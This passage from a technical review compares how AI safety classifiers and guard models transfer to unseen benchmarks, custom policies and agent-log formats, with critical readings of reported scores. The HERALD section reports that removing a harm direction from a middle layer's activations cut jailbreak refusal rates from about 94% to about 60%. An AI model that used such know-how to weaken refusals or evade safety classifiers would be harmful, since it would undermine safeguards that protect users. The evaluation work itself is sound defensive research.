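A classifier can also learn related tasks alongside the main one. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters to judge safety, detect refusals, name the category of harm from 14 options and identify the jailbreak strategy from 11. The training loss is the sum over tasks. For tasks in which several labels can apply at once, each label i has a score s_i and a correct answer y_i of 1 or 0, and contributes

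−[y_i log σ(s_i) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − σ(s_i))].

The training examples come from WildGuard, and GPT-4.1 added harm categories and jailbreak strategies to them. At inference, the model's outputs on the extra tasks can override a "safe" verdict. For example, if the model predicts any harm category, the text counts as unsafe.

| Rule for flagging a prompt (F1) | OpenAI Mod. | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
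|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety verdict only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The harm categories raise the average by 0.7 points, all of it from the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, where flagging more prompts can't lower the score. On the three that also contain harmless prompts, the average falls by 1.5 points, and the score on OpenAI Moderation, the only held-out benchmark of the three, falls by 4.0. The extra labels therefore work much like a lower threshold. On responses, the same rule raises the HarmBench score by 2.1 points and slightly lowers the scores on the other three benchmarks, which leaves the average at 82.7. Zaratiana and colleagues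 chose the harm-category rule because it had the best average on these test sets, so the 0.7-point gain is slightly overstated.

The ablation can't show whether training on the extra tasks improves transfer, because every row uses the same trained model. Training on the harm categories may also have improved the model's plain safety verdict. Testing this would require retraining the model without the harm categories.

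GLiGuard's other results suggest that an average score is a poor basis for choosing an encoder. Using only its safety verdict, GLiGuard scores 73.0 on OpenAI Moderation, close to WildGuard's 72.1. It has less than a twentieth of WildGuard's parameters, and its training examples come from the same source. On XSTest-Resp, however, it scores 75.0 and WildGuard scores 94.7. GLiGuard's second-place average on responses depends on SafeRLHF, a benchmark where published scores for the same model differ widely. Without SafeRLHF, GLiGuard averages 82.1 under the harm-category rule, and WildGuard averages 88.5.

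### What each comparison isolates

The table lists what else changed in each comparison besides the objective or the way of scoring.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Also different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning against verdict only, 1B (Na) | Base model, examples, schedule | Knowledge from GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning | −0.1 F1, mostly on familiar sources |
| Reasoning against verdict only, 8B and 4B (Sreedhar and colleagues) | Base model, examples | Knowledge from the model that wrote the reasoning | +2.3 and +4.0 F1 on held-out sets |
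| Reasoning on against off, 8B (Chegini and colleagues) | Base model, examples | Possibly knowledge from GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning | −26 points of recall at 1% false positives |
| Encoder with heads against 1B reasoning model (Na) | Examples | Base model, size, architecture | +1.5 F1 |
| Text under each label against direct verdict (Lek and colleagues) | Weights | Training suited only one of the two | +4.1 F1 |
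| Harm categories against safety verdict only (Zaratiana and colleagues) | Weights | Strictness | +0.7 F1 on prompts, 0.0 on responses |

Reasoning is the only change to the objective that has had a reasonably clean test. It probably improves F1 on some held-out benchmarks, partly by passing on knowledge from a larger model, but it makes the classifier's scores less useful when false alarms must be rare. The advantages reported for classification heads and for modelling the text could come from the base model or the training instead. None of these studies retrained its classifiers with one dataset held out at a time, so even the results for reasoning depend on which few benchmarks were absent from the training data.

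## Experiments on unseen policies and input formats

A benchmark can differ from a classifier's training data in its prompts, its rules, and the format of its text. A guard model trained on chat prompts may have to apply a bank's rules on investment advice or classify a log of an AI agent's actions. Some guard models take the rules as part of their input, so in principle they can apply a new policy without retraining.

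### How a guard model reads a policy

A policy-conditioned guard model receives a list of rules r along with the text x. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, train a model of this kind with the loss

L = −log p(y | r, x),

where y is the correct verdict under those rules. A model that ignores r must give a sentence the same verdict on every benchmark. A model that applies r can call the sentence harmful under one benchmark's policy and harmless under another's.

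Llama Guard checks text against all its categories at once, then outputs a verdict and the numbers of any categories violated. ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian check one category at a time, and evaluators count the text as unsafe if any answer is yes. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) notes that newer models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral take a policy from the deployer, whereas Qwen3Guard has a built-in one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends supplying a policy when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier for each risk.

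A model trained with rules in its input may not learn to use them. If the rules are the same in every training example, the model can reach the same loss by ignoring them and memorizing which texts are unsafe. Replacing the first Llama Guard's policy with OpenAI's category descriptions barely raised the model's score on OpenAI's benchmark, which was an early hint of this problem.

### Guard models against their base models

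In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested five guard models on familiar and unfamiliar policies. They compared each with a general-purpose, instruction-tuned model from the same family and gave every model the policy of the benchmark it was tested on.

Aegis 2.0 represents a familiar policy because its categories resemble those that many guard models train on. The unfamiliar policy comes from FinancialRisk, a set of 2,333 test prompts in eight categories, including financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. The table gives F1 scores.

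| Guard model | Aegis 2.0, guard | Aegis 2.0, general model | FinancialRisk, guard | FinancialRisk, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73 | 72 | 58 | 54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77 | 83 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 84 | 82 | 65 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 84 | 84 | 70 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

The drop from Aegis 2.0 to FinancialRisk is weak evidence because the two benchmarks differ in much more than their policies. The comparison with general models is stronger because both models in a pair classify the same prompts under the same rules. Four of the five guard models score lower than their general counterparts on FinancialRisk. The exception, Llama Guard 3 1B, scores barely more than a filter that flags everything, which would get about 56 at most.

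ShieldGemma 2B's threshold might simply be too high. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 48%, so a lower threshold could help. The threshold is less likely to explain Llama Guard 3 8B's result. Its precision is about the same as the general model's (80% against 79%), but its recall is 55% against 83%. Lowering its threshold would raise recall but probably reduce precision. Safety training seems to have made this model worse at applying a policy it hadn't seen.

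### Training on altered policies

Augmented Policy Training is meant to prevent this by changing the policy during training. Liu, Baldini and colleagues took 24,096 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and added a copy of each with an altered policy.

Category deletion altered 16,344 of the copies by removing between one and five categories at random and renumbering the rest. A prompt about injecting drugs might violate category 5 in the original policy and category 3 in the altered one. The altered policy always keeps at least one category that an unsafe prompt violates, so the verdict never changes, but the model has to read the list to name the right category.

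The other 7,752 copies come from guideline editing, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrites the policy so that a safe prompt becomes unsafe. It expanded an existing category in 2,964 cases and added a new one in 4,788. For example, asking whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal is safe under the original policy but unsafe under a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. The model trains on both versions, so it can't classify both correctly without using the policy.

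The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the original prompts. The last column measures how well the models name the violated categories.

| Model | Aegis 2.0, F1 | Do-Not-Answer, recall | FinancialRisk, F1 | FinancialRisk, category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, no guard training | 72 | 95 | 54 | 19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87 | 62 | 71 | 2 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 87 | 78 | 83 | 39 |
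| Gemma-2-2B, no guard training | 82 | 74 | 81 | 19 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87 | 64 | 75 | 1 |
| Augmented Policy Training | 87 | 57 | 80 | 34 |

The 1B Llama model scores an F1 of 83 on FinancialRisk, matching Granite Guardian 8B and beating Llama Guard 3 8B by 18 points and ShieldGemma 9B by 13. It is less accurate at naming the violated category, where Llama Guard 3 8B scores 53 and ShieldGemma 9B scores 62. The Gemma version recovers most of the performance lost in ordinary fine-tuning on FinancialRisk, but doesn't beat the model it started from.

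The last column shows the clearest sign of memorization. After ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama model's category F1 fell from 80 on Aegis 2.0 to 2 on FinancialRisk. The model had probably learned what each category number meant in Aegis 2.0 and kept using those meanings when the list of categories changed.

Liu, Baldini and colleagues also trained the Llama model with each alteration alone and tested it on FinancialRisk:

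| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 99% | 55% | 71 |
| Original prompts, duplicated | 99% | 51% | 67 |
| With category deletion | 98% | 64% | 77 |
| With guideline editing | 50% | 100% | 67 |
| With both | 90% | 78% | 83 |

Duplicating the data didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from having more examples. Some of it may come from the model becoming stricter. Guideline editing only turns safe examples into unsafe ones, which raises the unsafe share of the training data from 51% to 67%. The Qwen team had found that this balance affects how a guard model treats borderline items. The rise in category F1 from 2 to 39 is better evidence that the model had started to use the policy, because strictness can't explain it.

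The team used 800 other FinancialRisk prompts for validation during development, so FinancialRisk is not a fully held-out test. The paper's two other tests, on medical ethics and government regulations, contain only unsafe prompts. The new model caught 99% of the medical ethics prompts and 77% of the government regulation prompts, while the untrained Llama model caught 95% and 90%.

Neither alteration turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one, because Liu, Baldini and colleagues considered that change too error-prone to automate. The model therefore never learns that removing a rule can make a prompt acceptable. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a later guard model for text and images that is also trained on edited policies, with each label recomputed from the edited rules.

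### Roblox Guard's mixture of taxonomies

A developer can also vary the policy by combining datasets without merging their categories. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) did this for Roblox, a gaming platform, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 384,233 examples from Aegis, WildGuard, BeaverTails and their own synthetic data, keeping each dataset's original categories and definitions. Language models generated the synthetic data, about 45% of the total, after being given Roblox's policy, whose 25 categories cover matters such as spam and soliciting donations.

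They then retrained the model without the synthetic data, without written reasoning, and with a single fixed instruction format. None of the training data came from the first four benchmarks below.

| Benchmark (F1) | Full model | No synthetic data | No reasoning | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.1 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 77.1 | 87.6 | 83.4 |
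| SafeRLHF | 69.9 | 64.5 | 71.0 | 69.1 |
| Roblox's own benchmark | 79.6 | 20.3 | 82.3 | 80.7 |

The 59-point loss on Roblox's benchmark shows how poorly the public datasets cover the company's rules. It doesn't measure transfer, because the synthetic data came from the same policy as the benchmark. The drops of 21 points on OpenAI Moderation and nine on XSTest are more relevant to transfer. Training on Roblox's rules seems to have helped the model apply other policies.

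Even this is uncertain, because the model without synthetic data was oddly weak. WildGuard scores 72.1 on OpenAI Moderation after training on only one of the three public datasets. The model without synthetic data also failed to produce valid answers on HarmBench, so formatting errors may have lowered its other scores. Removing the synthetic data nearly halved the training set. A better test would keep the training set size fixed and compare separate taxonomies with a merged one.

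### One case in five formats

A guard model may also have to classify familiar harms in an unfamiliar format. For *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. They kept the original prompts and responses and also had a language model rewrite them as long conversations, logs of one AI agent using tools, and logs of several agents working together. An unsafe reply might become a log in which an agent picks a malicious tool, or in which a reviewing agent ignores a privacy warning and lets data leak.

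They used the resulting data to train UniGuard from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Besides the usual classification loss, they added a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for representing versions of the same case similarly. Each version i becomes a vector z_i of length 1. Let P(i) be the other versions in the batch with the same case and label, and A(i) all the items that i is compared with. The loss for version i is

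L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_(p in P(i)) log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_(a in A(i)) exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ],

where z_i·z_p is the similarity of the two vectors and τ is set to 0.07. Suppose a batch contains one matching version and 30 other items. If all 31 are equally similar to version i, the loss is log 31, or 3.43. If the match has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.5, the loss falls to 0.35.

A third term, the calibration loss, discourages the model from being more confident about one version than its answers on the others justify.

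Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks. ATBench contains agent logs in a new layout, PolicyGuardBench pairs logs of web agents with written policies, and DynaBench pairs conversations with custom rules. Its training data included agent logs but no custom policies.

| Model (F1) | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
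| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| With calibration loss | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 |
| With contrastive loss | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| With both (UniGuard) | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

UniGuard scores 45.1 points higher than the model it started from, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data already gives a gain of 32.1 points. Removing the contrastive loss from the full model lowers the score by 20.5 points. This drop overstates the contrastive loss's value, because the calibration loss lowers the score when used without it. When the calibration loss is left out, adding the contrastive loss raises the score by 13.5 points.

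The exact loss formula may not matter much, since two other losses that link versions of a case gave averages of 68.4 and 69.1. Calling these versions "the same case" is also imprecise, because the language model's instructions were to write a new case with the same label and type of failure, without copying the original.

The calibration loss barely improves F1 but makes confidence thresholds transfer better. Pham and colleagues set a threshold on development data so that the model would classify at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a reviewer. On the three new benchmarks, UniGuard classified 73% to 78% of cases itself, compared with 34% to 42% without the calibration loss.

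The same training lowered average F1 by 0.35 points across eight standard tests of prompts and responses, and changed it by at most about one point on any single test. There was no improvement even though six of the eight tests share a source with the 1,000 training cases. Qwen3Guard could probably already detect most of the harm in these datasets, but not harm in a log of tool calls. UniGuard got better at classifying the new formats but not ordinary text. The standard benchmarks alone would therefore not reveal the 45-point gap between the two models on other tests.

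Part of that difference may come from flagging more items. If half of a benchmark's items are unsafe, a filter that flags everything scores 67, about what UniGuard scores on ATBench.

### Recognizing harm and applying a rule

Hoover and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these two skills. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on safety datasets, one on conversations with custom rules, and one on a mixture of the two. The custom-rule dataset has rules such as refusing discounts or avoiding religion, and no list of safety categories. All three went through the same stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

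| Training data | WildGuardTest, F1 | DynaBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom rules | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Safety training added 39 points on WildGuardTest but only 7 on DynaBench. Training on custom rules added 49 points on DynaBench and 27 on WildGuardTest. It therefore improved harm detection much more than safety training improved the application of custom rules. Released guard models also apply custom rules poorly, with WildGuard scoring 20.9 on DynaBench and Llama Guard 3 scoring 13.1.

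DynaBench includes rules against things that aren't harmful, such as offering a discount, so a low score on it doesn't mean that a model has a poor concept of harm. The 68.0 on WildGuardTest is more informative, because it shows that a model can detect a good deal of harm by understanding a written description of it, without learning a harmfulness signal from safety datasets. Good scores across several safety benchmarks therefore don't prove that a model has learned such a signal. The safety-trained model still scores 11.6 points higher on WildGuardTest, but its training data included WildGuard's, so some of that lead may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style and labels.

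The 27-point gain may also be inflated by a low starting score. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) measured a score of 78.9 for Qwen3-4B on WildGuardTest after writing policy lists for it, though their set-up was different.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models follow a policy when it becomes more permissive. They took unsafe examples and deleted only the rules they violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues had trained on both safety data and custom rules, switched in only 36%. It is larger and has a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training. On another benchmark, shuffling the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdicts, lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

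*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with images, where models often recognize risky content but don't reliably follow a changed policy. Recognizing harm can thus interfere with applying a rule, especially when a deployer such as a medical service needs to allow sexual or anatomical terms that other policies restrict. Li and colleagues trained their own 4B model to name the rule behind each "unsafe" verdict. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, the model was right 72.2% of the time, slightly more often than DynaGuard-8B at 71.8%.

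## The same method on different base models

A classifier's ability to transfer may come partly from its base model, which has already learned a lot about language and often something about refusing harmful requests. Comparing released guard models can't settle this, because they differ in too many other ways. Mohammad and Bayazıt ran a cleaner test that changed only the base model. They used HERALD, a classifier that reads the activations of an existing chat model without changing its weights.

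### How HERALD works

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations for every token. HERALD uses only the vector for the prompt's last token, written h_l at layer l.

At each layer, Mohammad and Bayazıt find the direction that best separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. If μ_l(harm) and μ_l(safe) are the two groups' average vectors, the direction is

v_l ∝ S_l^(−1) [μ_l(harm) − μ_l(safe)],

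where the matrix S_l measures how much prompts with the same label differ from one another. The difference between the averages points from harmless towards harmful. Multiplying by the inverse of S_l gives less weight to features that vary widely within each group, such as those tied to a prompt's length or style.

A new prompt then gets one number per layer, the cosine of the angle between its vector and the harm direction:

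p_l = (h_l · v_l) / (|h_l| |v_l|).

On Llama-3.1-8B, these numbers usually start near zero for harmful prompts and rise to 0.4 or more in the late layers. For harmless prompts, they stay flat or fluctuate around zero. HERALD summarizes the curve of these numbers across layers with seven features. The example below uses an invented five-layer curve of 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with an onset threshold of 0.2.

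| Feature | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Value at the last layer | 0.5 |
| Average over all layers | 0.2 |
| Rise from first layer to last | 0.5 |
| Curvature, the average of \|p_(l+1) − 2p_l + p_(l−1)\| | 0.1 |
| Share of steps on which the curve rises | 3 of 4 |
| Onset layer, the first one above the threshold | 4 |
| Value at the onset layer | 0.3 |

The threshold is the 90th percentile of the training data values. A neural network with 288 parameters turns the seven features into a probability of harm.

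### Results on four base models

Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on the training split of WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, and tested it on eight prompt benchmarks. They repeated this on four chat models of similar size. They also tested two simpler methods: a linear classifier on the model's embedding of the prompt, and a classifier that uses the change in activations between fixed layers. They call their metric macro-F1, but the scores look like ordinary F1 on the harmful class.

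| F1 | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 84.9 | 86.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 92.1 | 95.8 | 94.3 | 98.4 | 6.3 |
| Aegis | 82.4 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 6.3 |
| XSTest | 90.8 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 95.8 | 5.0 |
| ToxicChat | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.6 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 69.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 4.7 |
| HarmBench | 98.6 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 1.2 |
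| SimpleSafetyTests | 95.9 | 98.4 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 3.6 |
| *HERALD, average* | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 4.6 |
| *Activation changes, average* | 81.9 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 3.4 |
| *Embedding classifier, average* | 80.5 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 84.7 | 5.7 |

The choice of base model matters about as much as the choice of method. HERALD's average varies by up to 4.6 points across base models. On the same base model, HERALD beats the embedding classifier by 4.2 to 7.3 points and the other method by 2.8 to 4.7. The embedding classifier on OLMo2 scores 84.7, the same as HERALD on Qwen3. But most of the variation in HERALD's average comes from OLMo2, since its averages on the other three models are within 1.6 points of one another.

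These averages are higher than they would be on a more balanced set of benchmarks. A filter that flagged everything would average about 70, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts and about 89% of WildJailbreak is harmful. On WildJailbreak alone, that filter would score about 94, which is higher than HERALD scores with Qwen3 as its base model.

Part of the average also does not measure transfer, because some of the benchmarks overlap with the training dataset, WildGuardMix. WildGuardTest is its test split, although leaving that benchmark out changes each of the four averages by at most about 0.3 points. WildGuardMix also contains prompts from Aegis and imitations of XSTest's categories, and it shares a source of real chats with WildJailbreak. On the four benchmarks without these overlaps, HERALD averages 86.2 with OLMo2 as the base model and between 81.9 and 82.6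 with the other base models.

OLMo2's advantage on those four benchmarks depends on the method. With the embedding classifier, OLMo2 averages 80.2, Qwen3 80.1, Mistral 79.7 and Llama 76.5. Qwen3 does better on ToxicChat with the embedding classifier (66.4) than with HERALD (62.7). On this evidence, none of the four models is clearly the best base for transfer.

HERALD's scores vary more across base models on ToxicChat than on any other benchmark, and ToxicChat accounts for about a third of the gap between OLMo2 and Qwen3. False positives may partly explain this. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, HERALD wrongly flagged 2.9% of prompts with OLMo2 and 4.6% to 6.1% with the other models. Because few ToxicChat prompts are toxic, differences this small can noticeably change F1. For example, if 13% of prompts are toxic and a classifier catches 80% of them, raising its false-positive rate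 from 3% to 6% lowers F1 from 80 to 73.

### Base model, classifier and training data

Another experiment by Mohammad and Bayazıt separates the effect of the base model from that of the classifier more clearly. They trained five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and a random forest, on only the last layer's activations. The best and worst classifiers on any one base model differed by 1.5 to 3.0 points in average F1, while the best and worst base models with any one classifier differed by 2.8 to 5.3 points. OLMo2 came first with all five classifiers, by at least 2.2 points.

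Changing the base model can affect HERALD's score more than using the whole curve instead of only its final value. HERALD scores 84.7 on Llama and 87.8 on OLMo2 with only the final value, and 86.3 and 89.3 with all seven features.

Training data can matter more than the base model. When Mohammad and Bayazıt trained HERALD on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix, its scores on HarmBench and XSTest fell by 8.5 to 12.7 points. Changing the base model had moved those scores by at most 5.0 points. OLMo2 still led Llama and Mistral by more than three points with Aegis, so its lead doesn't depend on WildGuardMix. It also led after training on HarmBench alone, but that result is hard to interpret because HarmBench has no harmless prompts and the paper doesn't name the source of the harmless training examples.

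The base model seems to matter most when training data are scarce. With 100 training samples, HERALD's scores on WildGuardTest ranged from 77.3 for Mistral to 83.7 for OLMo2. With the full training set, Llama, Mistral and OLMo2 scored within 1.6 points of one another. WildGuardTest is a test split from the training source, so the gap may not narrow as much on held-out benchmarks.

Small differences in score between base models may not be meaningful. Switching Qwen3-8B into its reasoning mode and refitting HERALD lowered the average from 84.7 to 83.4, even though HERALD reads the prompt before any reasoning begins. Qwen3 trails Llama and Mistral by only slightly more than this 1.3-point drop.

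### Why OLMo2 might lead

OLMo2's safety training is one possible explanation. *GR-SAP* (2026), a paper on keeping chat models safe during fine-tuning, measured how often four models gave harmful answers to WildJailbreak prompts. The rates were 1.5% for OLMo2, 10.5% for Llama 3, 41.5% for Qwen2.5 and 62.7% for Mistral. A model that has learned to refuse such prompts might represent them more distinctly, which would make them easier for a probe to detect.

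HERALD's harm direction seems connected to refusal. Mohammad and Bayazıt removed it from one middle layer while the models responded to 200 jailbreaks that they would normally refuse. The refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0% on Llama and from 93.0% to 58.5% on OLMo2. Removing it from an early or late layer had a much smaller effect.

But Mistral doesn't fit this explanation. It gave harmful answers about six times as often as Llama 3, yet HERALD averages 86.3 on both. Also, *GR-SAP* tested Qwen2.5, not Qwen3, so its ranking may not apply to all of HERALD's base models.

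OLMo2 may also have done better because it was already familiar with the benchmarks. The Allen Institute for AI made OLMo2, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so OLMo2's safety training may have included similar prompts or even the same ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt checked for overlap between HERALD's training data and WildJailbreak by selecting 412 test prompts with little shared wording and unfamiliar attack strategies. OLMo2 scored 95.7 on these and Llama 93.1, the same 2.6-point gap as on the full benchmark. But the 412 prompts could still include some that OLMo2 saw in its own training. That wouldn't obviously explain its lead on ToxicChat, though.

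*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* also reports the best results with OLMo2, using a similar method called MLPM. MLPM measures a prompt's distance from the average harmful and average harmless prompt at several layers, then takes a weighted combination of the results. On the same eight benchmarks, it averages 90.2 on OLMo2, 88.3 on Llama, 87.6 on Mistral and 86.0 on Qwen3.

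The two papers may not be independent evidence. Each also tested two simpler methods on the four base models, which gives 64 scores per paper. All 64 of Mohammad and Bayazıt's scores are 1.4 to 3.9 points below their closest counterparts in the MLPM paper. Results from separate experiments would normally differ less evenly, with some scores higher and some lower. A consistent difference in set-up might explain the pattern, but until someone identifies one, OLMo2's lead needs confirmation from another team.

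Fomin's held-out experiments give some separate support for Qwen's low position. The gap between cross-validation AUC and held-out AUC was about twice as large on two small Qwen models as on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Larger and smaller versions of the same guard model

Base models also differ in size. Mohammad and Bayazıt mention tests on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters but report no results from them. Lek and colleagues tested released guard models, and their scores allow a rougher comparison of sizes within two families. The scores compared here are averages over six benchmarks. PHTest, which contains only harmless prompts with alarming words, is kept separate from the average.

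| Guard model | Average F1 | Average AUPRC | PHTest correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 80.0 | 92.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 82.5 | 94.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 94.1 | 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.3 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 74.6 | 87.7 | 89.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 35.7 | 71.8 | 98.0 |

The 8B version of Qwen3Guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest version, but its F1 is only 2.8 points higher and its AUPRC only 1.4 points higher. On BeaverTails, its AUPRC is slightly lower. It improves more on PHTest, where the false-alarm rate falls from 32% to 20%. Greater size seems to help Qwen3Guard avoid flagging harmless prompts that contain alarming words more than it helps it detect additional harm.

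ShieldGemma's F1 rises by 39 points from 2B to 9B and then falls by the same amount at 27B. A badly placed threshold explains part of the 2B model's low F1, but the model also ranks ordinary user text less well than the 9B model does, with an AUPRC on ToxicChat of 59.7 compared with 80.0.

The threshold can't explain the 27B model's result, because AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold and the 27B model's is lower than the 9B model's on all six benchmarks. On the replies in XSTest-Resp, the 27B model's AUPRC is 54.6 and the 9B model's is 91.2. But the Qwen team reported much higher F1 scores for the 27B model, which suggests that the low results come from an error in running it rather than a real loss of ability. The F1 scores the team reported are close to the 9B model's, so tripling ShieldGemma's size may have made little difference.

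Lek and colleagues also tested Granite Guardian at 2B and 5B, but these are different releases, so the gap between them doesn't isolate size.

### Guard models built on Qwen

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models from several base-model families. Its benchmark has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a collection of harmful requests and attacks, and the safe ones come from real chats. Four reasoning models answered the prompts, and the guard models judged the prompts, the written reasoning and the final responses. Three language models set the labels by majority vote, and human annotators handled items for which the models gave no verifiable evidence.

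The eight guard models built on Qwen did best as a group, with an average F1 of 87.0 on prompts, 76.1 on reasoning and 81.4 on responses. The other ten average 66.8, 58.5 and 61.8. The gap is about as large on English prompts, so the Chinese text doesn't explain it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model's own capabilities are a key factor.

Release dates and training data make that conclusion doubtful. All eight Qwen-based models date from 2025 or 2026, while seven of the other ten are from 2023 or 2024. Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million training examples and PolyGuard 1.91 million, compared with 86,759 for WildGuard and 10,500 for ShieldGemma. The most useful comparisons are between guard models that share a base model:

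| Base model | Guard model | Training examples | Prompts | Reasoning | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Guard 3 | Not published | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NVIDIA's NemotronGuard | 514,617 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3Guard | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | YuFeng-XGuard | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

NemotronGuard and Llama Guard 3 have the same base model, but NemotronGuard scores 13 to 15 points higher and comes close to Qwen3Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which isn't built on Qwen either, scores 87.0 on prompts, the same as the Qwen group's average. Much of the Qwen group's lead could therefore come from newer and larger training sets. But Llama Guard 4 came out in 2025 and scores only 66.5 on prompts, so being new isn't enough for a high score.

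Some of the scores may not measure transfer either. Octopus, one of the Qwen-based models, was trained on S-Eval, which supplied the benchmark's unsafe prompts. Several of S-Eval's creators also worked on YuFeng-XGuard, whose in-house training data are unpublished. A Qwen model was one of the three annotators, and Qwen models wrote about half of the reasoning and responses. The source of the text seems to make little difference, at least for Qwen3Guard 8B, whose scores on text from Qwen and text from Google's Gemma are within half a point of each other.

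Model size has uneven effects on this benchmark. YuFeng-XGuard scores the same on prompts at 0.6B and 8B, but the larger model scores 7.7 points higher on reasoning. The large version of PolyGuard scores 7.6 points higher than the small one on prompts and 16.7 points higher on reasoning. Llama Guard 3 scores 24.8 points higher on prompts at 8B than at 1B, although the two sizes come from different releases of Llama.

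Qwen3-8B was the weakest of HERALD's four base models, yet two of the best guard models here are built on it. These results are compatible because HERALD measures what a small classifier can detect from fixed activations, while guard-model training changes the weights, often with more than a million examples. After such training, even the type of model matters less than one might expect. Na's small encoder, for example, matched larger Llama models.

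### Choosing a model to train further

A developer who plans to train a guard model needs to know which model to start from to get the best results after training, and existing transfer scores may not predict this well. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CompanionSafe* for AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. The harms they cover include manipulation and control as well as more familiar ones such as encouraging self-harm.

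Three models were fine-tuned on the same 16,846 examples with the same settings and random seed. The test set contains 857 examples produced by the same process as the training data. The "before" scores come from the two guard models using their own policies.

| Starting model | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 35.4 | 77.5 | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general model | – | 75.3 | 68.3% |
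| Qwen3Guard 8B | 56.1 | 69.9 | 67.0% |

Qwen3Guard transferred much better than Llama Guard 3 to these unfamiliar harms, but it was the worst of the three after training. Its earlier safety training doesn't seem to have helped, since the general model from the same family did slightly better. Liu, Baldini and colleagues had similarly found that four of five guard models applied financial rules less well than general models from the same families.

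F1 is less informative than accuracy here because 62% of the test examples are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 76. The models rank in the same order on both measures. Liao and colleagues trained each model only once, so the 1.3-point difference in accuracy between the two Qwen models could easily be chance.

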